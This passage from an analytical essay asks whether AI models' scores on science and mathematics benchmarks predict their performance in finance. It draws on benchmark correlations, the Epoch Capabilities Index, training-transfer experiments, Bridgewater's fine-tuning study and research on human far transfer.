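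Release dates cause a bigger problem. Suppose three developers each release a model in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and every newer model beats every older one at both science and finance. Within each year, however, the order in finance is the exact reverse of the order in science. Ranked from worst to best, the nine models take places 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 in science and 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 9, 8, 7 in finance. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks add up to 24, so the rank correlation is

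1 − (6 × 24)/(9 × 80) = 0.8

That is higher than any of Epoch's medians, although in every single year the best model at science was the worst at finance.

Epoch warns about this effect. Its data for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so their ranking on it can differ more from their ranking on other tests.

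Which correlation to use depends on the forecast. Someone who wants to know whether the models of 2028 will beat those of 2026 at both science and finance can reasonably use the correlation pooled across years, because the question is about change over time. But if one company announces a remarkable proof and an investor wants to know whether its model also beats rivals at valuing businesses, the investor needs the correlation among models from the same date. That correlation is probably lower, and there is less data to estimate it.

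### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

The agreement between benchmarks led Epoch AI to combine them into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch's *Overview*. No model has been run on all of them, so Epoch links the benchmarks through the models they share. One model's scores on an old test and a newer one show roughly how much harder the newer test is, which lets Epoch compare models that have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

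Epoch AI uses the item response formula again, with a whole benchmark in place of a single question. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope (another name for discrimination). According to Epoch's *Methodology*, all of these are estimated together from the scores alone, not from a model's size, date or maker. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, because scores near the floor or the ceiling provide little information about its capability. Epoch then rescales the results so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

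How steeply a test's scores rise with general capability can matter as much as its difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 per cent and 72 per cent. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points of ECI on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. So the same improvement in general capability could produce a large gain on one finance test and a modest gain on another of equal difficulty.

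As in other model-based measures, "difficulty" here means difficulty for AI models. Epoch AI cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field. It publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for finance. Ho and colleagues call the assumption that one number captures a model's capability "over-simplified", though they find that the resulting ranking of models matches what users would expect.

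### What one number leaves out

Epoch ran a principal component analysis to see how much a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the rest as possible, and so on.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores. Its largest weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model high on this component is better at nearly everything. They ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which contains research-level mathematics problems. Most of the remaining components were no larger than those Epoch found in random data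 of the same shape.

The second component was borderline statistically significant. Its largest positive weights were on benchmarks for agents: The Agent Company, which sets assignments in a simulated workplace (0.42), two tests of computer use (0.37 and 0.35), and a factory-building game (0.33). Its large negative weights were on two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The analyst read this as "good at agentic tasks" but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said the pattern described Claude. The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

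Among models of equal general ability, those that were stronger at the hardest mathematics tended to be somewhat weaker at office-like work. This complicates a forecast about finance, because building a client's spreadsheet resembles the office-like benchmarks, while proving a theorem resembles the mathematical ones. The effect is small, though, and Epoch estimated each missing score in its table from the five most similar models, which can make the data look tidier than they are. The weakness also did not last. The models in this analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and a later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

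### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would explain so much. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes its own work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

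Benchmark scores look much the same in the deep and contingent worlds, but they support different forecasts. In the deep world, the Riemann proof suggests that AI will also get better at banking work, however Anthropic achieved the proof. In the contingent world, progress in banking depends on whether someone has also paid for thousands of practice valuations and for experts to mark them. Epoch describes this second case as one where "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for".

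The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. A few years later, models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks at once. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries stronger evidence. Even that isn't conclusive, because material bought for one industry might turn out to help far beyond it.

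Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure that no model has seen it in training, and checking whether the scores still follow the general component. If they did, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly also attract more attention than the rest, which would bias any collection of benchmarks.

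A private finance test could also help show whether scores in different fields rise together because of a general ability or because developers train for each field. Suppose two models have the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but only one developer bought training data from banks. The models should do about equally well on the test if a general ability explains their scores, but the model without the bank data should do worse if training for each field does. This comparison requires developers to disclose what data they bought, which they seldom do. Controlled training experiments avoid that problem because the researchers choose the training data themselves.

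The reason for the correlations was still unknown in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), which adds a third possible explanation, the length of text over which a model can reason coherently. It also reports some signs that models' abilities are general. Models have improved at puzzles from a secret Epoch game that developers are unlikely to have trained them on, and they write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch is less sure that these abilities extend to work that is hard to check, which includes an analyst's judgement of which risk matters most.

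### Four axes in place of one

Placing people on the same scale as AI models creates a further problem. In the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, researchers added groups of people to Epoch's data as if they were models. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average person ranked as more capable than experts with doctorates. Average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as ARC-AGI, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. The researchers restored the expected order by removing eight benchmarks.

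In late August 2026 the lab tried a better remedy, which was to give each test-taker four abilities. Each benchmark has four positive weights, one for each ability, and a difficulty. With abilities θ₁ to θ₄, weights *a*₁ to *a*₄, difficulty *d* and a guessing floor *g* (0.25 for questions with four options), the expected score is

*g* + (1 − *g*) × S(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + *a*₃θ₃ + *a*₄θ₄ − *d*)

where S is the same S-shaped curve as before. The computer is not told what the four abilities are. It looks for the abilities and weights that best reproduce the scores, and the researchers name each axis afterwards from the benchmarks that draw on it most purely. The table shows what they found.

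| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | Biology and chemistry questions, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group, including committees of experts |
| Agentic Capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with skilled generalists; on trend to pass committees of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, a visual physics test | Above average people; on trend to reach experts by spring 2027 |
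| Legacy QA | Older question sets | Unknown, since nobody ran these tests on recent models |

The first two rows are direct evidence on whether success at hard tasks predicts success at easier ones. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects from freelancing sites, and human graders compare each result with the work of a paid freelancer. On tasks of this kind, the best models had only reached the level of a "skilled generalist", an educated person working outside their own field, while on science questions they had overtaken everyone.

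Science and agentic work come out as separate axes because test-takers who do well at one don't reliably do well at the other. The human results probably contribute a lot to this split. Skilled generalists scored 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing, but people from the same group scored 72 per cent at operating a computer in unfamiliar software. Many models had the opposite profile. The split doesn't contradict Epoch's correlations, because two separate axes can rise together across models, as height and weight do across children. It does mean that a model's position on the science axis leaves its position on the agentic axis uncertain.

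The lead in science is less impressive than it looks. The best model scored 81 per cent on a set of chemistry questions, against 43 per cent for chemists with doctorates, but the lab points out that every model on this axis since 2023 has beaten the human baselines. The lab thinks the axis measures breadth of factual recall more than the ability to do science. The earlier study includes a similar warning about work in general, that an expert-level score does not mean a model can replace the expert.

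The four-axis model was fitted to sparse data. Only 6 per cent of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. When the researchers used the scores alone, different runs of the program produced different sets of axes. They got a stable set only by assuming that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. With these assumptions, the model predicted left-out scores far better than a single-axis model did. This is good evidence that more than one axis is needed, but weaker evidence for these particular four.

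Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, with the largest shift on the agentic axis. Those four runs put people much lower on that axis, with models about to overtake every human group. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The comparison that matters most for finance is therefore the least certain, because it depends on a handful of measurements of people doing long tasks.

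The formula adds up the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. On a benchmark that weights science and agentic work equally, a model with abilities of 4 and 0 gets the same expected score as a model with 2 and 2. Zhou and colleagues would predict that the first model fails any task that needs both abilities, because their demand scales require a model to be good enough on every scale at once. Building a buyout model seems closer to their description, because an agent that can't edit the workbook will fail however well it reasons. The lab tried a version of the formula in which a benchmark needs all its abilities at once, but the computation did not converge.

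The lab's data include one finance benchmark, PRBench Finance, which the earlier study added as a test case for professional work. It grades written answers against a rubric and gives the model no tools, so it tests advice more than making spreadsheets. The lab lists a human baseline of 79.6 per cent for committees of experts, but that figure is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not their score on the tasks. One such benchmark cannot show whether finance belongs with science, with agentic work or on an axis of its own.

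### The general factor and what it may measure

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension behind many different scores. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac looked for the same pattern in AI. Their paper, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reports that in human data the average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation.

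Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They found consistently positive correlations among scores on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, along with a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. But Ilić and Gignac left open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. A pupil who crammed for every exam can have the same grades as a quick learner but do worse in a new subject.

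Newer studies find the general factor again but also give reasons not to rely on it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) confirmed one general factor across 10 benchmarks and 156 models. The researchers then gave ten models from 2025 some tests that clinicians use on patients. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening a box already known to be empty. Eleven people who could see the record of their moves scored about 98 per cent. With the same record, GPT-5 scored 63 per cent when it saw the boxes as pictures, and 99 per cent when the researchers added a text description containing no new information. Several other models scored close to zero on the harder picture version. Even if the general factor is real, models can therefore have weaknesses that human test scores would not lead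 us to expect.

There may be other broad factors besides the general one. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity, found a single creativity factor across 83 models that accounted for 81.5 per cent of the variation between six creative domains. The factor remained after the researchers controlled for abstract reasoning, which suggests that creative work draws on something that reasoning scores don't measure. Finance might have a similar factor, but testing for it would require scores from many models on several finance benchmarks.

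Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined whether the general factor has weakened over time. When he pooled models from different years, one component explained 90 per cent of the variation on five benchmarks. He then compared models within shorter periods, which removes much of the inflation caused by differences in release date. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent for the next six months, and 64 per cent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If that decline is real, science scores have become a poorer guide to performance on other tasks even as they have risen sharply.

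This result may not be real. The last period contains only four models, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are unrelated. Krakauer says that so few cases cannot confirm a second factor. Some of the older tests had also become too easy by then, and when all models score above 90 per cent, the small remaining differences are partly noise.

A different objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor in language models is largely a proxy for size. Larger models do better on almost everything, so if a method ignores size, its effect will look like general ability. In his Oxford master's thesis, Kearns built a model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn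 influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method that uses the principal components of other benchmark scores.

His data come from an open leaderboard, where models differ enormously in size, and the factor may behave differently among the few giant models at the top. Still, the same reasoning applies to finance. If size drives both science and finance scores, the two will rise together as long as developers improve models by enlarging them. A gain in science from some other source, such as a year of practice on formal proofs, may not raise finance scores.

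The factor also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that most new benchmarks since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the newest models. Adding more coding tests to an index makes a model that is good at coding look more capable in general. The essay accepts that benchmark scores usually rank models correctly, but argues that they do not show how much better one model is than another, because the size of the gap depends on the curve that the statistician chose.

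### Rank is not level

The correlations show whether models that score higher in science also tend to score higher in finance, but a bank deciding whether to hand over work to a model needs to know how well it does that work. For example, three models could score 60, 80 and 95 per cent in science and 3, 6 and 11 per cent in finance. The rank correlation would be 1 because the order is the same in both fields, and the ordinary correlation, which takes the size of the gaps into account, would be 0.97. The best of the three would still fail 89 per cent of the finance test. A straight line fitted to the three points predicts that even a model scoring 100 per cent in science would score only about 11.5 per cent in finance.

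If every finance score were 60 points higher, at 63, 66 and 71, neither correlation would change. The same correlations could therefore describe a technology that is useless to a bank or one that could take over a good part of the work.

Real scores show the same difference between ranking well and scoring well. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional tasks, listed a model from April 2025 that came fourth of 41 on GPQA with 79.0 per cent, and tenth of 29 on its Finance Agent benchmark with 31.7 per cent. A model from September 2025 scored 61.4 per cent on GPQA and 24.8 per cent on Finance Agent. The model that was better in science was also better in finance, as the correlations would suggest, but both scored low on Finance Agent. Scores also depend heavily on the test. For example, the April model scored 68.6 per cent on CorpFin, another of the company's finance benchmarks.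 Both models are long out of date.

Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three work benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they think a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

To predict a model's finance score, and not just its rank among other models, a forecaster needs to know how difficult the finance test is for models. In an invented example, a science benchmark has a difficulty of 140 on Epoch's scale, a finance benchmark has a difficulty of 165, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 73 per cent in science and 18 per cent in finance. To score 73 per cent in finance, a model would need an ECI of 175.

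Those extra 25 points are a little more than the 20 that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which came out about 14 months later. At that pace, finance would trail science by roughly a year and a half. Someone who expects finance to follow science needs an estimate of this lag, and the single-scale model can provide one if progress stays steady and general. But the estimate depends on the finance benchmark's difficulty, 165, which can't be worked out from science scores alone, however many there are.

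## Whether training in maths and science improves work in finance

Training experiments can help distinguish between the "deep" and "contingent" explanations, which correlations between benchmark scores can't do. Researchers train a copy of a model on mathematics alone, then test both the copy and the original on other tasks. If the third premise holds as a causal claim, the copy should do better than the original at easier professional work it wasn't trained on.

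Whether the copy gets better at finance depends a good deal on how researchers train it. In supervised fine-tuning, they give the model worked solutions, often written by a stronger model, and adjust it until it reproduces them word by word. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and a program scores each one, usually by checking the final answer. The training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

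### What mathematics training does to other skills

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers had tuned them all for reasoning, and all did well at mathematics. The paper used twelve benchmarks, none of them about finance: four in mathematics, four that need other kinds of reasoning (science questions, medical exam questions, programming and planning), and four that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

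To measure transfer, they first calculated each model's proportional gain over its earlier version on every benchmark:

gain = (score after − score before) / score before

They averaged these gains within each group of benchmarks and defined a Transferability Index:

index = 100 × (average gain in the other group) / (average gain in mathematics)

An index of 50 means that a model's proportional gain elsewhere was half its gain in mathematics. A negative index means that the model got worse elsewhere. For most of the models, gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher indices than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, whatever their size.

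Because the models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions from a larger model, and another learned from the answers alone, through reinforcement learning. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
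|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

After training, the two copies were almost equally good at these mathematics problems, but one followed instructions much better than the other. So a mathematics score alone is a poor guide to whether the training helped or harmed a model's other abilities.

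On the benchmarks that need little reasoning, the index was −41.2 for imitation and +29.3 for reinforcement learning. The positive figure depends heavily on one test, CoQA. Since the index divides by the starting score, the rise from 10.0 to 28.2 on CoQA counts as a gain of 182 per cent, and without it the index would be about 5. A planning test with a similarly low starting score dominates the index for other kinds of reasoning. The printed values for that index (68.6 for imitation and 79.6 for reinforcement learning) don't match the printed scores, which give about 86 and 84. The raw scores are more reliable, and they show that reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with science and programming.

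One example suggests what goes wrong with imitation. The researchers asked both copies for a resignation email and counted the words whose ranking among the likely next words had changed since before training. The reinforcement learning copy's email had 14 such words, and the imitation copy's had 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which suit a long worked solution but not a resignation email.

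The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* refines the explanation by identifying the deciding factor as whether a model learns from text it wrote itself. If it does, its gains spread to other fields even when the training is supervised.

### From mathematics to finance

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did include finance, along with law and medicine, and found a less encouraging result for reinforcement learning. It compared 18 open models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, before and after that training. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they were trained in and lost 3.19 points in other fields. One coding model gained 30 points in coding and lost 23 in other fields.

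They also trained three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on questions from other fields. Training on mathematics or code improved performance on the other, but did little for law, medicine and finance. Training on those less structured subjects somewhat improved performance on mathematics and code. If this asymmetry is real, it counts against inferring competence in finance from success on hard scientific tasks, because that inference requires transfer from mathematics to finance. But these results combine finance with other fields, so the pattern for finance alone could be different.

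Huan and colleagues may have reached a different result partly because they started from a different kind of model. Their base model had not yet learned to answer questions properly, as its score of 10 per cent on CoQA suggests, so almost any practice at answering might have helped it. Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to imitate long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, so it had less to gain.

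The most direct evidence on finance alone comes from *Fino1* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 models on four sets of financial questions. Two of its comparisons are relevant to transfer, one between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and its mathematics version, and one between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training the same base model to reason. Scores are in per cent.

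| Test | Qwen2.5-72B | Its maths version | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and text from company reports (FinQA) | 73.4 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 65.1 |
| Simpler questions on longer documents | 59.0 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Harder questions on very long documents | 14.7 | 5.0 | 42.3 | 38.7 |
| Formulas from standardised filings | 67.8 | 83.3 | 76.7 | 86.7 |

Both specialised models did better at formulas, the part of finance most like mathematics, but neither improved at finding the right figures in a report. The comparison is less reliable for the Qwen pair, because Qian and colleagues let models of that size write only 512 tokens (perhaps 400 words) per answer. A model that reasons at length could hit that limit before reaching its conclusion. DeepSeek's models ran under a different set-up.

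Training on finance itself worked better. Qian and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fewer than 10,000 financial questions, with reasoning written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its average score rose from 52.7 to 60.3 per cent, almost matching DeepSeek-R1, which is more than forty times larger. Some of the training questions came from the same collections as the test questions, which probably inflated the improvement. In a later version of the paper, they expanded the comparison to 29 models and again found that general reasoning models did worse in financial contexts.

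Some of that loss may come from how the researchers marked the answers. In *DianJin-R1* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba, DeepSeek-R1 trails DeepSeek-V3 on FinQA by only 1.5 points, against 8 in the earlier comparison. Reasoning ability helped on the other two financial tests, where R1 leads by 11.5 points on Chinese finance exam questions and by 10 on checks of whether customer service agents broke the rules.

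For *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) checked four public sets of financial calculations, corrected wrong answers and rewrote ambiguous questions. On one set, which other researchers had derived from FinQA, DeepSeek-R1 went from 0.9 points behind DeepSeek-V3 to 2.0 points ahead after the answers were corrected and the marking made stricter. On the set that needs the most knowledge of financial formulas, its lead grew from 12.5 points to 24. Faulty tests can therefore hide the benefits of maths and science training for finance, at least where the task is mostly calculation.

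Still, some models that are excellent at mathematics are worse at finance than ordinary models of the same size. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.2 per cent on MATH-500, while an ordinary Qwen model of that size scored 71.4 per cent. On the finance exam questions, the model trained by imitation scored 48.4 per cent and the ordinary one 69.4 per cent. The two models also differ in other ways, but the pattern resembles the damage that Huan and colleagues found after training by imitation.

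Zhu and colleagues mainly studied the effect of training on finance. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on exam questions, company reports and compliance checks, then used reinforcement learning on some of the harder exam questions. The model improved on all three financial tests, most of all on compliance, where its score rose from 56.5 to 96.0 per cent. It also improved in subjects outside the training data, rising from 81.0 to 88.2 on MATH-500 and from 44.95 to 58.59 on GPQA Diamond.

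That looks like transfer from finance to mathematics and science, and it agrees with the asymmetry that Hu and colleagues found. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the reasoning that the model was trained to imitate. The model may have picked up R1's general habits, such as working in steps and checking the result, and might have gained as much from R1's reasoning about chemistry or chess. Testing whether the finance content or these habits produced the gain would require training another copy on equally long R1 solutions from a different field.

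The models in these experiments are all open models from 2025 or earlier, and all except DeepSeek's are small by current standards. The 2026 revision of the paper by Hu and colleagues still stops at 32 billion parameters, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains one of the largest models on mathematics alone and then tests it on finance. Huan and colleagues found that the training method mattered more than size, which is a weak reason to expect similar results from larger models. The companies that own the largest models could run this experiment, but they have little reason to publish the results.

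### Fine-tuning on investors' own labels

The most informative finance experiment of 2026 used a large model, with 235 billion parameters, but trained it on finance rather than mathematics. In June, five researchers at Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund, described the experiment in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. They wanted to automate the sorting that investors do before they read anything closely.

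The test had six tasks. A model had to decide whether a news article is relevant to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals the direction of interest rates, and whether a research document helps to answer an investor's question. It also had to tell repeated boilerplate from new analysis in research documents, and find where the boilerplate begins in a document and in an email. Bridgewater's investors supplied the correct answers. They find the tasks trivial but have trouble explaining how they decide. For example, they rated an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as not relevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant.

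Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 per cent with a prompt that simply stated the task. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and automatic methods of improving the prompt did not raise it further. The best frontier model reached 78.2 per cent. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Bridgewater's investors wanted at least 80 per cent before they would trust a system in their daily work.

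The researchers then trained Qwen3-235B, an open model that scored 44.8 per cent before training. They first used labels bought from non-expert contractors, but the resulting models did badly because many labels were wrong. So they trained a model on the flawed labels, had it re-label the same documents, and sent the investors only those where the new and old labels differed. After training on the corrected labels with reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B scored 84.7 per cent on documents it had not seen. It made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost roughly a fourteenth as much to run.

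Both firms gain from this result. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the training service that the researchers used, and Bridgewater wants clients to believe that it has something its competitors can't buy. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Bridgewater's own version of the report, says that the pay of those responsible depends partly on the firm's revenues. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* also says that both companies stand to gain, and adds that the numbers come from their own evaluation. At least one person at Bridgewater may have an opposing interest. According to Fortune (2024), Greg Jensen, its co-chief investment officer, invested his own money in OpenAI's first funding round and was one of the first investors in Anthropic.

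The missing details are a bigger problem than the motives. The researchers don't report the number of test documents, the scores on each task or how often two investors agree with each other. If investors agree only 85 per cent of the time, the trained model is already about as good as anyone could measure. Half of the tasks also mostly involve finding boilerplate, which most people wouldn't call investor judgement.

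The newer GPT-5.4 cost 43 per cent more to run than GPT-5.2 but was only marginally more accurate on these tasks. In a later project, the same laboratory trained another model to write database queries, using data that experts had checked. Bridgewater reports that this model was more accurate than two newer frontier models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, at 12 to 15 per cent of their cost. The result suggests that good training data can still matter when the competing general models are newer, although writing queries isn't financial judgement.

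### Missing ability or missing information

The Bridgewater result could mean that frontier models lack the ability to make financial judgements, or that nobody had told them what Bridgewater's investors care about. More training in mathematics might supply the missing ability in the first case, but it can't teach a model which articles one particular fund finds interesting.

Most of the evidence suggests that the models' errors came from missing information. Better instructions alone closed roughly 70 per cent of the gap between the frontier models with the basic prompt and the fine-tuned model. One instruction concerned small share listings, which are financial news but don't interest an investor who studies whole economies. A clever analyst who had just joined from another fund could easily get that wrong.

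Other studies found similar effects. Zhu and colleagues gave an untrained 72-billion-parameter model their compliance checks, and it scored 55.5 per cent, barely better than guessing. When they turned the company's guidelines into separate questions and had the same model answer them one at a time, it scored 95.0 per cent. Splitting up the work probably contributed to the gain, along with the information in the guidelines. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4o access to a library of financial formulas, and its accuracy rose from 83.2 to 91.6 per cent.

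The last few points of accuracy at Bridgewater are harder to classify. The investors couldn't put the remaining differences into words, but the open model learned them from examples. The frontier models may have lacked either tacit information, which the labels contained, or the ability to recognise significance without a rule. Putting several hundred labelled examples into a frontier model's prompt would help to decide between these explanations. If its accuracy rose to about 85 per cent, the model had only needed to see the investors' choices. Experienced analysts from other funds could also take the test. If they did no better than GPT-5.5, the test would be measuring Bridgewater's own preferences more than skill in finance.

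Noticing that information is missing is a separate ability, and it matters at work because a new analyst who doesn't know the accounting standard can ask about it only if she realises that it matters. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by taking finance exam questions and removing a premise that the answer depends on. In one example, a question about a government bond no longer contained enough information to work out how far its yield would fall. GPT-5.1-mini still chose 25 basis points (a quarter of a percentage point) and gave its confidence as 85. Across the benchmark, general models did best, reasoning models came second and models specialised in finance did worst. The ranking may be poor evidence about the effect of finance training, because several of the finance models were small and old, and Dai and colleagues capped the answers of the models they ran themselves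 at 1,024 tokens. But neither extra reasoning nor extra finance training reliably taught the models to notice missing information.

Alexandr Wang argued that the remaining barriers are know-how and access, not intelligence. The Bridgewater result fits this fairly well, because a modest amount of expert labelling made an open model outperform every frontier model in the test. It fits less well with Munchau's claim that an AI able to prove a great theorem "can do your job", because someone still had to collect the labels.

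### Far transfer in people

People often defend the inference with human examples, such as the physicist who becomes a successful trader. Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for training in one field that helps in a distant one. They have looked for it for more than a century, with mostly disappointing results.

In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles. Much of the improvement disappeared when the shapes or sizes changed. Thorndike later compared the progress of more than 8,000 American pupils on a reasoning test over a school year, and found that the subjects they took made little difference. He thought hard subjects seemed to produce good thinkers mainly because good thinkers chose them.

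People can know a principle and still not recognise where it applies. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some people had just read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads, but most of these readers didn't use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help.

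More recent research on chess, music and memory training has had similar results. In a 2017 review, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet found that the benefits for school subjects or general intelligence shrank towards zero in the better-designed experiments, which gave the comparison group another engaging activity.

Training in one subject does sometimes improve reasoning in others. In the 1980s, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Richard Nisbett followed American graduate students and found that two years of psychology greatly improved their statistical reasoning about everyday problems. Medicine helped too, but chemistry made almost no difference. This is relevant to finance because investors, like psychologists and doctors, constantly deal with noisy evidence about people. Schooling as a whole also seems to have some general effect. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018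 that each additional year raises intelligence test scores by about one to five points.

### Why quantitative funds hire scientists

Quantitative funds, which trade according to statistical models, have hired physicists and mathematicians for decades. The best-known is Renaissance Technologies, founded by Jim Simons, a distinguished geometer. He recruited mathematicians, physicists and speech recognition researchers, usually without any experience in finance, and the firm built one of the most profitable funds in history. Bridgewater made the Yale statistician Jasjeet Sekhon a chief scientist in 2018, and has also hired David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's question-answering system Watson.

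These careers look like far transfer, but selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 graduates would make good quantitative researchers, and that doctoral programmes in physics admit 50 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Then 53 per cent of the physicists would make good researchers, compared with 10 per cent of all graduates. A fund would therefore do better to recruit physicists even if their physics training taught them nothing it could use.

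Studying physics probably does teach physicists something useful for finance. A physicist at a quantitative fund cleans data, writes code and tries to separate a faint signal from noise, much as she did in the laboratory. This is closer to near transfer, because the work has hardly changed even though the subject has. It also explains why funds seldom have physicists read loan agreements or advise clients. Similarly, the Qwen and DeepSeek models trained for mathematics or reasoning scored better on financial formulas but not on company reports.

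Scientific ability is a less informative basis for selecting an AI model than for selecting a person. A physics doctorate is a good signal because human abilities tend to go together, and because a student can't easily get better at physics while getting worse at everything else. A developer can accidentally make a model better at one kind of task and worse at others. For example, the copy that Huan and colleagues trained by imitation gained 25 points on MATH-500 but lost 27 on following instructions.

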